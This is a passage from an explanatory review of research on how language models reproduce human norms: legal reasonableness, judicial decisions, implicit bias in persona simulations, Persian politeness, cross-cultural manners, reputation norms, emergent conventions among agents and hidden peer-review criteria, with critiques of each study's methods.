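To compare models with different groups of people, Patel and colleagues turned each group's 25 answers into a profile. They rescaled every question to run from 0 to 1, so that dollars would not swamp weeks, and measured how closely a model's profile **m** pointed in the same direction as a human group's profile **h**:

similarity = (m · h) / (‖m‖ ‖h‖)

A similarity of 1 means the two profiles have the same proportions. The researchers then built thousands of simulated answer sheets for each group by drawing answers at random from its members.

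| Groups compared | Average similarity to models | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.702 and 0.695 | 0.10 |
| White and non-white | 0.702 and 0.686 | 0.22 |
| Aged 45 or over and under 45 | 0.706 and 0.691 | 0.20 |
| With and without a bachelor's degree | 0.706 and 0.687 | 0.25 |

These differences are small. A randomly chosen simulated sheet from the graduates would be closer to the models than one from the non-graduates about 57% of the time. For men and women the figure is about 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

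The differences are statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The published statistics imply about 10,000 simulated sheets per group, all drawn from a survey of roughly 250 people, and simulating more sheets makes almost any difference significant without adding respondents. When the researchers compared the real answers one question at a time, human groups differed significantly on only three of the 25 questions: graduates accepted higher lawyers' fees, and men accepted higher interest rates and permit prices. Every family of models was closer to the graduates on fees, and four of the six were closer to men on interest rates.

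The consistent direction still deserves attention, because legal scholars have long argued that the law's "reasonable person" resembles the people who used to write the law. A larger survey with more non-white respondents would show whether the pattern is real. So far, the public's answers differ from the models' answers (10 days versus 90 for detention) far more than demographic groups' answers differ from each other.

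### What models learn from ordinary people

If models repeat numbers from statutes, they may have learned the law without learning what the public considers reasonable. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel designed a method to separate the two. Famous cases are a poor way to do this, because a model can simply repeat the ruling. For example, in 1999 a US judge ruled that no reasonable person would take a television advert offering a fighter jet for Pepsi points as a real offer. A model can repeat that ruling without having learned what the teenagers watching the advert thought.

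Arbel therefore used scenarios unlikely to be in the training text and borrowed the design of a clinical trial. He treated each new session with a model as a separate participant and assigned it at random to one version of a scenario. Because each session included only one version, the model couldn't adjust its answer to fit the contrast he was looking for. He then compared answers across versions and counted a model as aligned with people if the same change moved its judgment in the same direction as theirs, even if its scores were higher or lower overall.

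He used almost 10,000 simulated decisions to repeat three published studies of people. The first concerned negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Textbooks often explain it with a formula from the judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause. People rely more on whether others usually take the precaution, and so did the models.

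The second study, on consent, tested the models against an odd combination of views that people hold. People think a lie about what a transaction essentially is, such as passing off a contract as a petition, undermines consent more than a lie about another important fact, such as the price. They think so even when they believe the lie about the other fact affects the victim more. The models reproduced this combination. In the third study, the models, like ordinary consumers, judged hidden fees to be more enforceable than fair. Consumers' judgments on this were closer to the models' than legal professionals' were.

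These results are consistent with Patel and colleagues' because the two studies measured different things. Arbel found that models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters, and that their scores exaggerate some effects and understate others. A model could rate a longer detention as harder to justify and still give a number nine times too high. A court could therefore learn more by asking a model which facts would influence a jury than by asking it for a number of days.

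Arbel proposes that judges use models like a dictionary, to check what ordinary people probably think. A judge could still decide otherwise, but would have to acknowledge the disagreement instead of presenting a personal hunch as common sense. He also warns that models favour common views over rare ones. This suits a standard about ordinary people, but it can repeat the old mistake, described by feminist scholars, of treating men's experience as everybody's.

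Norms also change after a model's training ends. Arbel says that models therefore have a limited "half-life", and he calls the growing mismatch between a model and current norms value drift. For example, a model trained mostly on text from before remote work became common might misjudge how much notice an employer should give before calling staff into the office. A new survey would reveal the change, but a court that used the model to avoid the cost of surveys would not have one.

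### GPT against federal judges

Arbel compared models with members of the public. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, compared a model with professionals by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. It was based on a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025).

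The experiment varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with earlier rulings on the same point (precedent).

The judges responded more to sympathy than to precedent, while GPT-4o responded more to precedent, as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to act more like a human judge, and none worked. They call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the law as written and ignores other considerations.

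The second experiment compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on which state's law should apply to a car accident. The accident happens in Kansas or Nebraska, but the case comes to court in another state. Some participants sat in Wyoming, which has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Others sat in South Dakota, which has a standard that favours the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute.

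GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally expected answer every time, under both the rule and the standard. The judges sometimes departed from that answer. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, as legal theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to the University of Chicago Law School, some of the judges also made factual or legal mistakes.

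A perfect score means less under a standard than under a rule. The experiment counted every departure from the law as an error, but Posner and Saran point out that a judge who departs from the law when applying a standard may be using the discretion it grants. Choice of law is also a technical matter on which lawyers mostly agree. The experiment shows that the newer models are very reliable at such tasks, but it provides little evidence of how they would apply a standard like reasonable care, about which lawyers often disagree.

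### Is departing from the law a merit?

Posner and Saran argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, highlighted this reasoning. GPT-4o decided much as the students did, and Posner and Saran infer that it is a worse judge than the professionals unless students make better judges than professionals do.

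That inference assumes judges differ from students because they have learned to judge better. They may also have become more confident about following their own feelings. Sympathy for a defendant can reflect mercy, but it can also depend on accent, class or race. *The Generative Reasonable Person* cites the US Sentencing Commission's finding that Black men receive sentences 13.4% longer on average than comparable white men. The discretion that lets judges be kind also lets them be unfair, so an experiment that measures only how often they use it can't show whether they use it fairly.

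Formalism doesn't guarantee fairness either, because a model can be unaffected by details that people consciously find moving and still be influenced by ones that nobody mentions, such as dialect. A sympathetic portrait of a war criminal didn't sway GPT-4o, but in the dialect experiments above, models chose the death penalty more often when a defendant's statement was in African American English.

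*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) tested whether models can weigh law against justice. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the two considerations, while the models mostly ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would decide, but remained far more rigid than people.

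Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes an experiment on contracts in which one side runs into serious hardship. People sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss, whereas GPT-4o almost never shared it and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct.

Nunes and colleagues found that models applied rules more flexibly. They showed models and 115 people short stories about rules, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs that exists to prevent disturbance. A quiet guide dog breaks the wording of that rule without causing the disturbance it is meant to prevent, and a noisy parrot does the reverse. Models, like people, gave weight to both wording and purpose. This held for stories that the researchers wrote after the first group of models had finished training, so those models can't simply have memorised people's answers. In a later group of models, the correlation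 with people's average judgments was typically about 0.91.

The two sets of results are compatible if models can interpret a rule in light of its purpose but don't set it aside for reasons outside the rule. The guide dog case is about what the ban means. In the case of the ruined business partner, everyone agrees what the contract means, and the question is whether to insist on it. No experiment has yet tested the same models on both kinds of case, and the models in the existing studies also differed in age and in the instructions they were given.

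### Rigid judgments and ungrounded ones

A model can also depart too far from the law. For *JusticeAxis*, Tu and colleagues collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. One gave the court's actual decision, one applied the matching statute regardless of circumstances, and one argued from legal grounds that the record did not support.

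The researchers gave models the evidence, the possible statutes and comparable precedents, but not the charge or the outcome. They then compared the type of outcome and the length of the sentence to find which of the three judgments was closest to each model's outcome. The table shows the results for the 128 cases used in the evaluation.

| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the ungrounded judgment |
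|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

To describe which way a model fails, Tu and colleagues calculate

polarity = (rigid − ungrounded) / (rigid + ungrounded)

The score is (7 − 1) / 8 = 0.75 for GPT-5.6 and (26 − 58) / 84 = −0.38 for Gemma. All four commercial models have positive scores, and all three open-weight models, which anyone can download, have negative ones. Tu and colleagues conclude that the direction of failure changes with scale.

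Judging by the counts, stronger models made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but ungrounded mistakes fell faster, so most of the few that remained were rigid. GPT-5.6, for example, gave fewer rigid judgments than Gemma. Gemini had only 12 misses, too few to tell which way it leans. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash is about ten times as large as the other two open-weight models and its mistakes were still mostly ungrounded.

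The benchmark compares only outcomes, not arguments, so a model could match the court's sentence for a bad reason. It also uses the court's decision as the target, so a model that copied a prejudiced sentence would be marked correct.

### One reading everywhere

*JusticeAxis* has a recorded decision for every case, but many contested terms have several legitimate readings, and someone has to choose between them. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" to mean that a model settles on one reading and so bypasses the argument through which people would normally choose.

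Gur-Arieh and colleagues take their legal example from the insurance case in which Judge Newsom consulted a chatbot. The court had to decide whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", which could mean making a garden look better, maintaining its plants or reshaping the ground. A judge would usually compare these readings and defend one in public, and the losing side could appeal. The model confidently answered yes under some prompts and no under others, with a tidy explanation. Critics mostly worry that such answers are unreliable, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that even a perfectly reliable model would be a problem, because asking it presupposes that there is one correct answer.

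Gur-Arieh and colleagues consider an employer who asks a model for the most "qualified" applicant. If the model picks one meaning of the word, such as productivity or leadership, and returns a name, it has made a value judgment that the employer may mistake for a measurement. They call this normative smuggling. Their paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure how often this happens or how much harm it does.

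Consistency is valuable because people in similar situations can expect similar treatment. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' criminal sentences with those of judges and found that every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study treats this as a sign of greater accuracy. But anyone who always chose a typical sentence would do well on this measure, even if they missed what made a case unusual.

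Uniformity also reduces the influence of minority views. Suppose 60% of juries would accept 12 hours' notice from a landlord and 40% would not. Over 1,000 identical disputes, juries would find for the landlord about 600 times and for the tenant about 400 times. A model that always gives the most common answer would match the majority view in each dispute, but it would find for the landlord all 1,000 times.

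Disagreement among juries is also unfair, because the result depends on which jury a tenant gets. But it shows appeal courts and legislators that the standard is contested. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system that also uses disagreement to identify contested cases. A model judges each post under several rewordings of the same policy, and if the verdicts conflict, the system sends the post to people as a borderline case. This works only if the model's answers vary where people's do. On landlord's notice, the model's answers hardly vary, so such a system might never flag a dispute that would divide a jury.

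An early reading can also become permanent. Courts guard against this by deciding some cases narrowly, which leaves the larger question open for later judges. A model's answer is not limited in this way, and people may reuse it in contracts, guidance and the text that trains later models. If 24 hours became the standard answer there, a tenant who works nights and needs longer notice would have a harder time persuading anyone that the question was still open.

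## What do models assume in everyday choices and manners?

People make many everyday choices that no employer or court reviews, such as whether to book a doctor's appointment by app or by phone. Some people now leave these choices to AI agents. An agent without information about its user's preferences has to guess, and it may base the guess on the user's race, gender or politics.

### What models say and what their characters do

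*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) presents a way to look for such guesses. A model generates many fictional people from each group and plays each of them in the same situation, and the researchers compare what they do. In one test, the model generated 100 personas (fictional people with names, backgrounds and preferences) for each of three genders, then decided, as each persona, whether to leave home after a flood warning.

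The other situations were whether to join a protest against official advice, whether to share a negative article about a political opponent, and whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber. The researchers ran all four for gender, race and political ideology, which made 12 tests per model. In each test they measured

gap = highest group's rate of choosing an option − lowest group's rate

The researchers also questioned each model directly. For instance, they told it that somebody had decided to evacuate and asked for that person's most likely gender, with "unknown" as a possible answer.

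| Model | Direct questions: tests with a significant gap | Average gap (points) | Personas: tests with a significant gap | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 of 12 | 81 | 2 of 12 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 of 12 | 74 | 10 of 12 | 55 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 of 12 | 0 | 9 of 12 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 12 | 8 | 11 of 12 | 55 |

When GPT-4o played the personas, 99 of 100 Asian characters stayed away from the protest, while every Black and Native American character joined it. Li and colleagues conclude that newer models have less explicit but more implicit bias. But almost all of the increase in implicit bias happened between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-3 mostly made the same choice whichever character it played, so it may just have been bad at playing characters.

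The method also encourages differences between groups. When the model wrote each persona for the flood test, the researchers asked it how likely that person would be to evacuate, so it had partly made the decision before the warning arrived. When they left out that instruction, GPT-4o's gender and race gaps disappeared. The characters also had no equivalent of answering "unknown". The test therefore measures how a model portrays members of a group when it has to invent their behavior, which may differ from how it treats a real person.

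Some of the group differences that GPT-4o imagines are real. Li and colleagues found six predictions supported by several studies of people, such as that women evacuate more often than men, and GPT-4o's personas matched the direction of all six. The evacuation rates are less believable. About 73% of the personas defined by gender evacuated, compared with 39% of those defined by politics, even though real people have both a gender and political views.

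### An atlas of everyday choices

Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, extended the method to ordinary life. They took 268 activities from a US government survey of how Americans spend their time and paired each separately with race, gender identity and political ideology, which gave 804 pairings. For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable options and no hint of the trait. It then wrote 20 personas per group and chose an option for each persona. If the choices did not differ significantly between groups, it wrote a new situation, up to three attempts per pairing. Two researchers then removed situations that gave the trait away or made little sense, which left 506 cases.

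In one case, the persona has a spreading rash and can either book a slot at a walk-in clinic through an app or call a smaller clinic nearby. Eighteen of the 20 Asian personas chose the app, as did 13 White, 11 Black and 5 Hispanic personas, but no Pacific Islander or Native American personas did.

Twenty cases about race offered a choice between a formal channel, such as an app or a form, and an informal one. Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal channel 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian personas. The difference ran in this direction in 15 of the 20 cases. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. This is only modest evidence, because the researchers looked at five kinds of choice. An agent that assumed a Native American or Pacific Islander user preferred the informal channel might text a plumber instead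 of requesting a written estimate, which would leave the user with less evidence in a dispute.

Very conservative personas tended to prefer paper to digital options, and non-binary personas tended to choose privacy. In nearly half of the cases, all 20 personas in at least one group made the same choice, even though each had a different background and personality.

### How large a gap does chance produce?

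Suppose that race makes no difference and personas in all six groups choose the app with a probability of 50%. With only 20 personas per group, the observed rates will still vary. The standard deviation of one group's rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.112

or about 11 points. As in the AgentFairBench example, the highest and lowest of six such rates are on average 2.534 standard deviations apart, so

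expected gap ≈ 2.534 × 0.112 ≈ 0.28

Chance would therefore produce an average gap of about 28 points, so the researchers needed a significance test, which compares the observed gap with simulated gaps between groups that share the same true rate. In this example, chance would produce gaps above roughly 45 points less than 5% of the time. The gap in the rash case was 90 points.

A preliminary check did much less to filter out chance differences. The researchers first ran about a third of the personas and dropped any situation with a gap below 12 points. With six or seven personas per group, one persona choosing differently creates a gap of at least 14 points, so the check removed only situations where every group had the same rate.

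Repeated attempts also produce false alarms. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false positive, three attempts have a chance of

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Even if none of the traits mattered, about 115 of the 804 pairings would yield a case by chance. The search found far more, so chance can't explain most of the atlas.

However, the atlas cannot show how common such bias is, as Alexander and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing 506 by 804 gives 63%, but this is the success rate of a deliberate search. GPT-5.4 was given the trait to target, looked for situations that might divide the groups, and replaced the ones that didn't.

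The researchers also ran 306 of the cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. The groups came out in a broadly similar order in 92.8% of cases with Gemini and 94.1% with Qwen. But both models played personas written by GPT-5.4, and each description already included the person's attitude to the choice. If GPT-5.4 had by chance written several unusually cautious women, the other two models would have reproduced that pattern. The test would be stronger if each model wrote its own personas.

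### Which cases did people want reviewed?

Alexander and colleagues recruited 500 US adults to find out which cases people considered most important. Each rater saw two cases at a time from the set of 306 and chose the one that deserved priority for a bias review. Together they made 8,010 choices.

Different raters who saw the same pair chose the same case 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. When all the choices were combined, 36 cases still ranked clearly above average and 34 clearly below it, compared with a total of only about 17 when the choices were randomly shuffled. The top-ranked case was about waiting for a job interview, where 13 of 20 Pacific Islander personas joined the other applicants' conversation and every White and Asian persona sat apart. The lowest-ranked case was about whether to read an extra page of a bedtime story.

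Raters gave priority to cases with higher stakes and to those where a whole group chose the same way. The size of the gap mattered only for political ideology. Cases about gender ranked lowest on average. One of them, in which all 20 non-binary personas made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one, ranked 276th out of 306.

Some raters' written explanations suggest why certain cases escaped scrutiny. Raters often checked whether a difference seemed realistic and tended to dismiss it if it did. In one case, an unknown person tries the front door, and 16 of 20 female personas set off an outdoor siren, compared with 3 of 20 male personas. One rater objected that this portrayed women as scared, while another wrote that it "definitely fits". In another case, male personas called a caregiver more often than female personas did. A rater who believed women are more attentive to children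 thought those numbers must be wrong.

Raters rarely reasoned openly from stereotypes. In 13 of the 451 usable explanations, they defended a difference by citing a stereotype, and in 9 they rejected a difference because it contradicted a stereotype. But they may not have written down every stereotype they relied on. Alexander and colleagues suggest asking raters whether they would want an agent to decide for them on the basis of their own race.

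### Persian ritual politeness

The atlas used American activities and raters, but behavior that is polite in one country can be rude in another. When an Iranian taxi driver tells a passenger that the ride is free, the passenger should usually insist on paying. This is an example of taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they expect others to refuse, refuse offers they may later accept, and play down compliments. Persian speakers learn it mostly through experience rather than formal instruction.

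Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested whether models can take part in taarof, the Persian custom of ritual politeness. They wrote 450 short role-plays based on academic and cultural sources, and five native speakers reviewed them. Taarof is the expected response in about 70% of the role-plays. In the rest it would be out of place, for example when a colleague offers everyone a traditional drink and a refusal could seem disrespectful. Each model wrote a reply in its own words, and GPT-4 judged whether the reply met the expectation. GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones in 94% of a sample of 50.

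The researchers also gave 30 of the role-plays to 11 native speakers, 11 heritage speakers (people with a family connection to Persian) and 11 people who were not Iranian.

| Who answered | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when taarof was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34% to 42% | 76% to 93% |

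The five models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, did no better than foreigners when taarof was expected. Their mistakes were usually polite. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of its replies followed taarof when it was expected. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The models scored poorly partly because the prompts were in English. When the researchers translated the role-plays into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and the other models improved too. The larger models evidently contained more information about taarof than their English replies reflected. Training Llama 3 to prefer good replies over bad ones on similar material also raised its score, from 37.2% to 79.5%, on role-plays left out of the training.

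Some correct replies relied on unfounded assumptions about gender. GPT-4o met expectations 43.6% of the time when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when it was a man, although the right response was the same for both. When a woman offered to pay for dinner in one role-play, GPT-4o correctly insisted on paying, but explained that men customarily cover the meal, even though nobody had told it that its character was a man.

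### Manners in 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey used the same 150 scenarios in every society, each combining one of 15 ordinary behaviours, such as laughing, arguing or kissing, with one of 10 situations. People rated how appropriate each scenario was on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and the models estimated the average rating in each society.

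The researchers measured the size of the differences between societies separately from their pattern. Suppose the average ratings for a scenario in three countries are −1, 0 and 1. A model that estimates −0.4, 0 and 0.4 gets the pattern right but makes the differences 40% of their actual size. A model that estimates 0.4, 0 and −0.4 makes the differences equally small and also reverses the pattern.

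| Model | Size of differences compared with the survey | Correlation with the survey's pattern | Respondents further from their society's average than the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 58% |

All four models made societies look far too similar, and their answers correlated only weakly with how strict each society was about a given behaviour. Survey noise explains little of this weak correlation, since correcting for it raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

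The models often came closer to a society's average than its own members did (last column), which seems to contradict this. But the models had an advantage because they were estimating the average, while the respondents were giving their own opinions. Models can also do well within a society by reproducing judgments that people share nearly everywhere, such as that laughing suits a party better than a funeral. Within a typical society, their estimates across the 150 scenarios correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87.

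Models captured the pattern much better for some behaviours than others, with GPT-5's correlation at 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about how cultures differ on vulgar behaviour. This would fit the reporting bias described earlier, in which people rarely write about ordinary conduct, but 15 behaviours are too few to be sure.

When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth model's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But these default ratings were not especially close to Americans' survey answers. The models seem to default to their estimates of American manners, which are not entirely accurate.

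Using local languages helped less than it had with taarof. It raised the average correlation by 0.04 to 0.12, but no model reproduced the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. One weakness of the survey is that about 70% of respondents were students. But even when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about students, the correlation between its answers and the students' was only 0.30.

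The design of an older benchmark, NormAd-ETI, partly explains why models tested on it appear to know little about local etiquette. Models read 2,615 stories from 75 countries and decide whether someone's behaviour in each is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.8% when the prompt included the relevant rule and 65.3% when it named only a country (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026, *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*).

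For 30.5% of the stories, the correct answer is "neither" because the benchmark pairs the story with a rule that does not apply to it. If the prompt leaves out the rule, a model can't detect the mismatch. Gemini got none of these stories right, so its overall score of 65.3% came entirely from the other 69.5%, of which it answered about 94% correctly (65.3 / 69.5). This high accuracy is compatible with the survey results, because deciding whether behaviour is acceptable is probably easier than estimating how much more acceptable it is in one country than in another.

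### Who deserves a good reputation?

People also use unwritten norms to judge each other's conduct. If Anna refuses to lend money to Ben, her neighbours may think less of her, unless Ben is known for never helping anyone. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of such encounters. Each stated whether one person had helped another and whether the model already considered the second person good or bad. The model then had to rate the first person's reputation as good or bad.

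Almost all the models agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing to help one is bad. They disagreed about how to treat people with bad reputations. Researchers who study cooperation have names for the four possible norms:

| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing to help a bad person | Cooperation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
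| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only one close to stern judging. Nearly all models' verdicts also varied with the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, and varied more with the context of the encounter.

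The last column comes from a simulation of 100 people who repeatedly decide whether to help each other. The giver loses something by helping, and the receiver gains five times as much. Some people always help, some never do, and some help only those with good reputations. Others copy whichever strategy gains the most. A value of 1 would mean full cooperation. Shunning does badly because anyone who deals with a person with a bad reputation gets one too, so bad reputations spread.

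This ranking depends on everyone sharing the same opinion of each person. If people form their own opinions, Llama 3.3 70B's norm leads to almost no cooperation. Suppose Anna refuses to help Ben because she thinks he is bad. A neighbour who thinks he is good will condemn her, so people come to disagree about Anna too. Image scoring holds up better because it ignores what anyone thinks of Ben.

The researchers also told some models that their goal was to maximise cooperation. These models moved towards image scoring, which produces less cooperation than simple standing in the simulation with shared opinions. A model given a sensible goal can therefore still choose a norm that works against it. The simulation shows where each norm would lead if everyone fully adopted the model's verdicts. It does not measure how much influence models have.

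### How groups of models settle on a convention

So far, each model has judged alone, but agents from different users increasingly deal with each other and may develop shared habits. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, later published in *Science Advances* (2025), studied this with the naming game. They used groups of 24 agents, all copies of the same model, and a list of ten letters that served as possible names:

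1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees the ten letters in random order, together with a record of its own last five encounters.
3. Each picks a letter without knowing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain points. If not, both lose points.
5. Each agent adds the result to its record, and the program picks another pair.

The agents did not know that they belonged to a group, and they were rewarded only for agreeing with their current partner. Even so, every group settled on a single letter. With three of the four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this happened by about the 15th round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

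Although any letter would have worked equally well, some won much more often than others over many repetitions. For two of the models, this was easy to explain because their agents already preferred certain letters on their first turn. But groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents also favoured particular letters, even though the agents showed no significant preference on their first turn.

To find out how this happened, the researchers reduced the list to two letters, such as M and Q. In the example they analysed, agents chose both about equally often on their first turn. On the second turn, agents almost always kept their letter if it had matched their partner's and switched if it had not, which still favoured neither letter. The imbalance appeared on the third turn. After one sequence of two failed encounters, agents chose M 84.8% of the time, but after the same sequence with M and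 Q exchanged, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time. M then appeared in more successful encounters, which made agents more likely to choose it again, until the whole group used it.

Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that is absent from individuals, though more precisely it is absent from individuals with no history. Each agent tended to react differently to M and Q after certain experiences, but a test of its first choice could not reveal that. Most of the audits described so far start every request afresh, so they could miss such a preference. The letters were harmless, and the experiment did not test whether groups of agents develop shared preferences about people in the same way.

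The researchers also tested how hard it is to change a convention. After a group had agreed on one letter, they added agents that always used the other. Once there were enough of these agents, the rest of the group switched. It took more of them to overturn the letter that groups naturally favoured.

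## Do the reasons a model gives match what moved its decision?

The agents in the naming game gave no reasons for preferring one letter to another, but models that judge people usually give reasons for their decisions. A manager or an auditor may read these to check whether a decision was fair. This check works only if the reasons are faithful, meaning they identify what actually changed the decision.

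The reasons human judges give can also differ from what moved their decisions. In peer review, experts score a scientific paper and write comments to justify the score. Conferences ask them to assess qualities such as soundness and originality, but unwritten norms about what makes an impressive paper may also affect the scores. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to look for such norms in the scores and reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, mostly in computer science.

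### What makes a good paper?

The researchers first asked OpenAI's o3-mini why one paper might get a higher score than another, without showing it any papers. They asked 250 times and collected 20 answers each time. These answers are the model's stated criteria for a good paper.

To find out what the model sees in papers that reviewers actually preferred, they paired papers from the same conference whose scores differed by more than one standard deviation. They drew 5,000 pairs at random for the main analysis and then searched for explanations:

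1. o3-mini reads summaries of 50 pairs and proposes five hypotheses about why the lower-scored papers did worse.
2. A model checks each hypothesis against every pair by judging whether the higher-scored paper is better in that respect. It votes three times, and its more confident votes count for more.
3. o3-mini reads 50 of the pairs that no hypothesis fits and proposes five new hypotheses.
4. The search stops when fewer than 5% of the pairs remain unexplained.

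Four rounds produced 20 hypotheses, which together covered 97% of the pairs. GPT-4o then recorded which of the 20 qualities the human reviewers praised or criticised in their comments. The table shows some of the hypotheses and gives averages for the five that gained most and the five that lost most once the model saw the pairs.

| Weakness of the lower-scored paper | Model names it before seeing papers | Pairs it fits | Human reviews that mention it |
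|---|---|---|---|
| Few links to neighbouring fields | 6% | 77% | 1% |
| Demands much background knowledge | 2% | 59% | 7% |
| Unclear place in the related literature | 30% | 65% | 50% |
| Presentation too complicated | 14% | 50% | 45% |
| **Average of the five largest gains** | 15% | 61% | 21% |
| Not theoretically rigorous | 92% | 18% | 57% |
| Design over-engineered | 50% | 2% | 74% |
| **Average of the five largest losses** | 68% | 17% | 50% |

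The model nearly always named theoretical rigour when asked about its reasons in general. But when it compared real papers, it judged the higher-scored one more rigorous in only 18% of pairs and better connected to neighbouring fields in 77%. The qualities that gained most were what Bao and colleagues call storytelling and contextualisation, meaning how well a paper is presented and how well it explains where it belongs.

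The 61% that the paper describes as a share of the model's attention is the average percentage of pairs that each of the five hypotheses fits, and one pair can fit several hypotheses. The five hypotheses' share of the total for all 20 rose from about 9% to about 41%, which is still a large shift.

The human reviewers' comments resembled the model's general answers more than its findings. Across the 20 hypotheses, how often reviewers mentioned a quality correlated at 0.49 with how often the model named it beforehand, and at −0.14 with how many pairs that quality fitted. The reviewers' praise and criticism explained only 6% of the variation in their scores (R² = 0.06). Bao and colleagues infer that reviewers reward good storytelling without admitting it, because under scientific norms they are expected to talk about rigour.

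### Do the hidden criteria belong to the reviewers?

That inference depends at every step on OpenAI models, which summarised the papers, proposed the hypotheses, judged whether the hypotheses fitted and labelled the reviewers' comments. The 77% therefore measures how often a model considered the higher-scored paper better connected to other fields, not whether any reviewer noticed or cared about those connections.

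The 97% coverage is weak evidence, because a pair counts as explained if even one hypothesis fits. Suppose the model had tossed a coin to decide whether each hypothesis fitted. Just five hypotheses would then have covered

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

of the pairs. The individual rates are more informative, since they range from 2% to 77%, so the model clearly wasn't agreeing with everything. But a high rate can still mislead. If the model also found the lower-scored paper better connected in many pairs, depending on which one the question was about, the quality would say little about the scores. When the researchers swapped the order of the two papers, the model gave the same verdict 77% of the time.

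Some qualities are also easier to judge than others. A reader can see from a summary that a paper draws on psychology, but checking a proof takes hours. The model was less confident about hypotheses such as rigour, so its low rate there may partly reflect how hard they were to assess. Using full papers instead of summaries left 89% of verdicts unchanged, but a model may find a proof hard to check even in the full text.

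The low R² has other possible explanations. GPT-4o labelled each comment as praise, criticism or no mention, so a fatal error and a small quibble both counted as one criticism. Some reviewers are stricter than others, and reviewers' scores contain noise that no list of reasons could explain.

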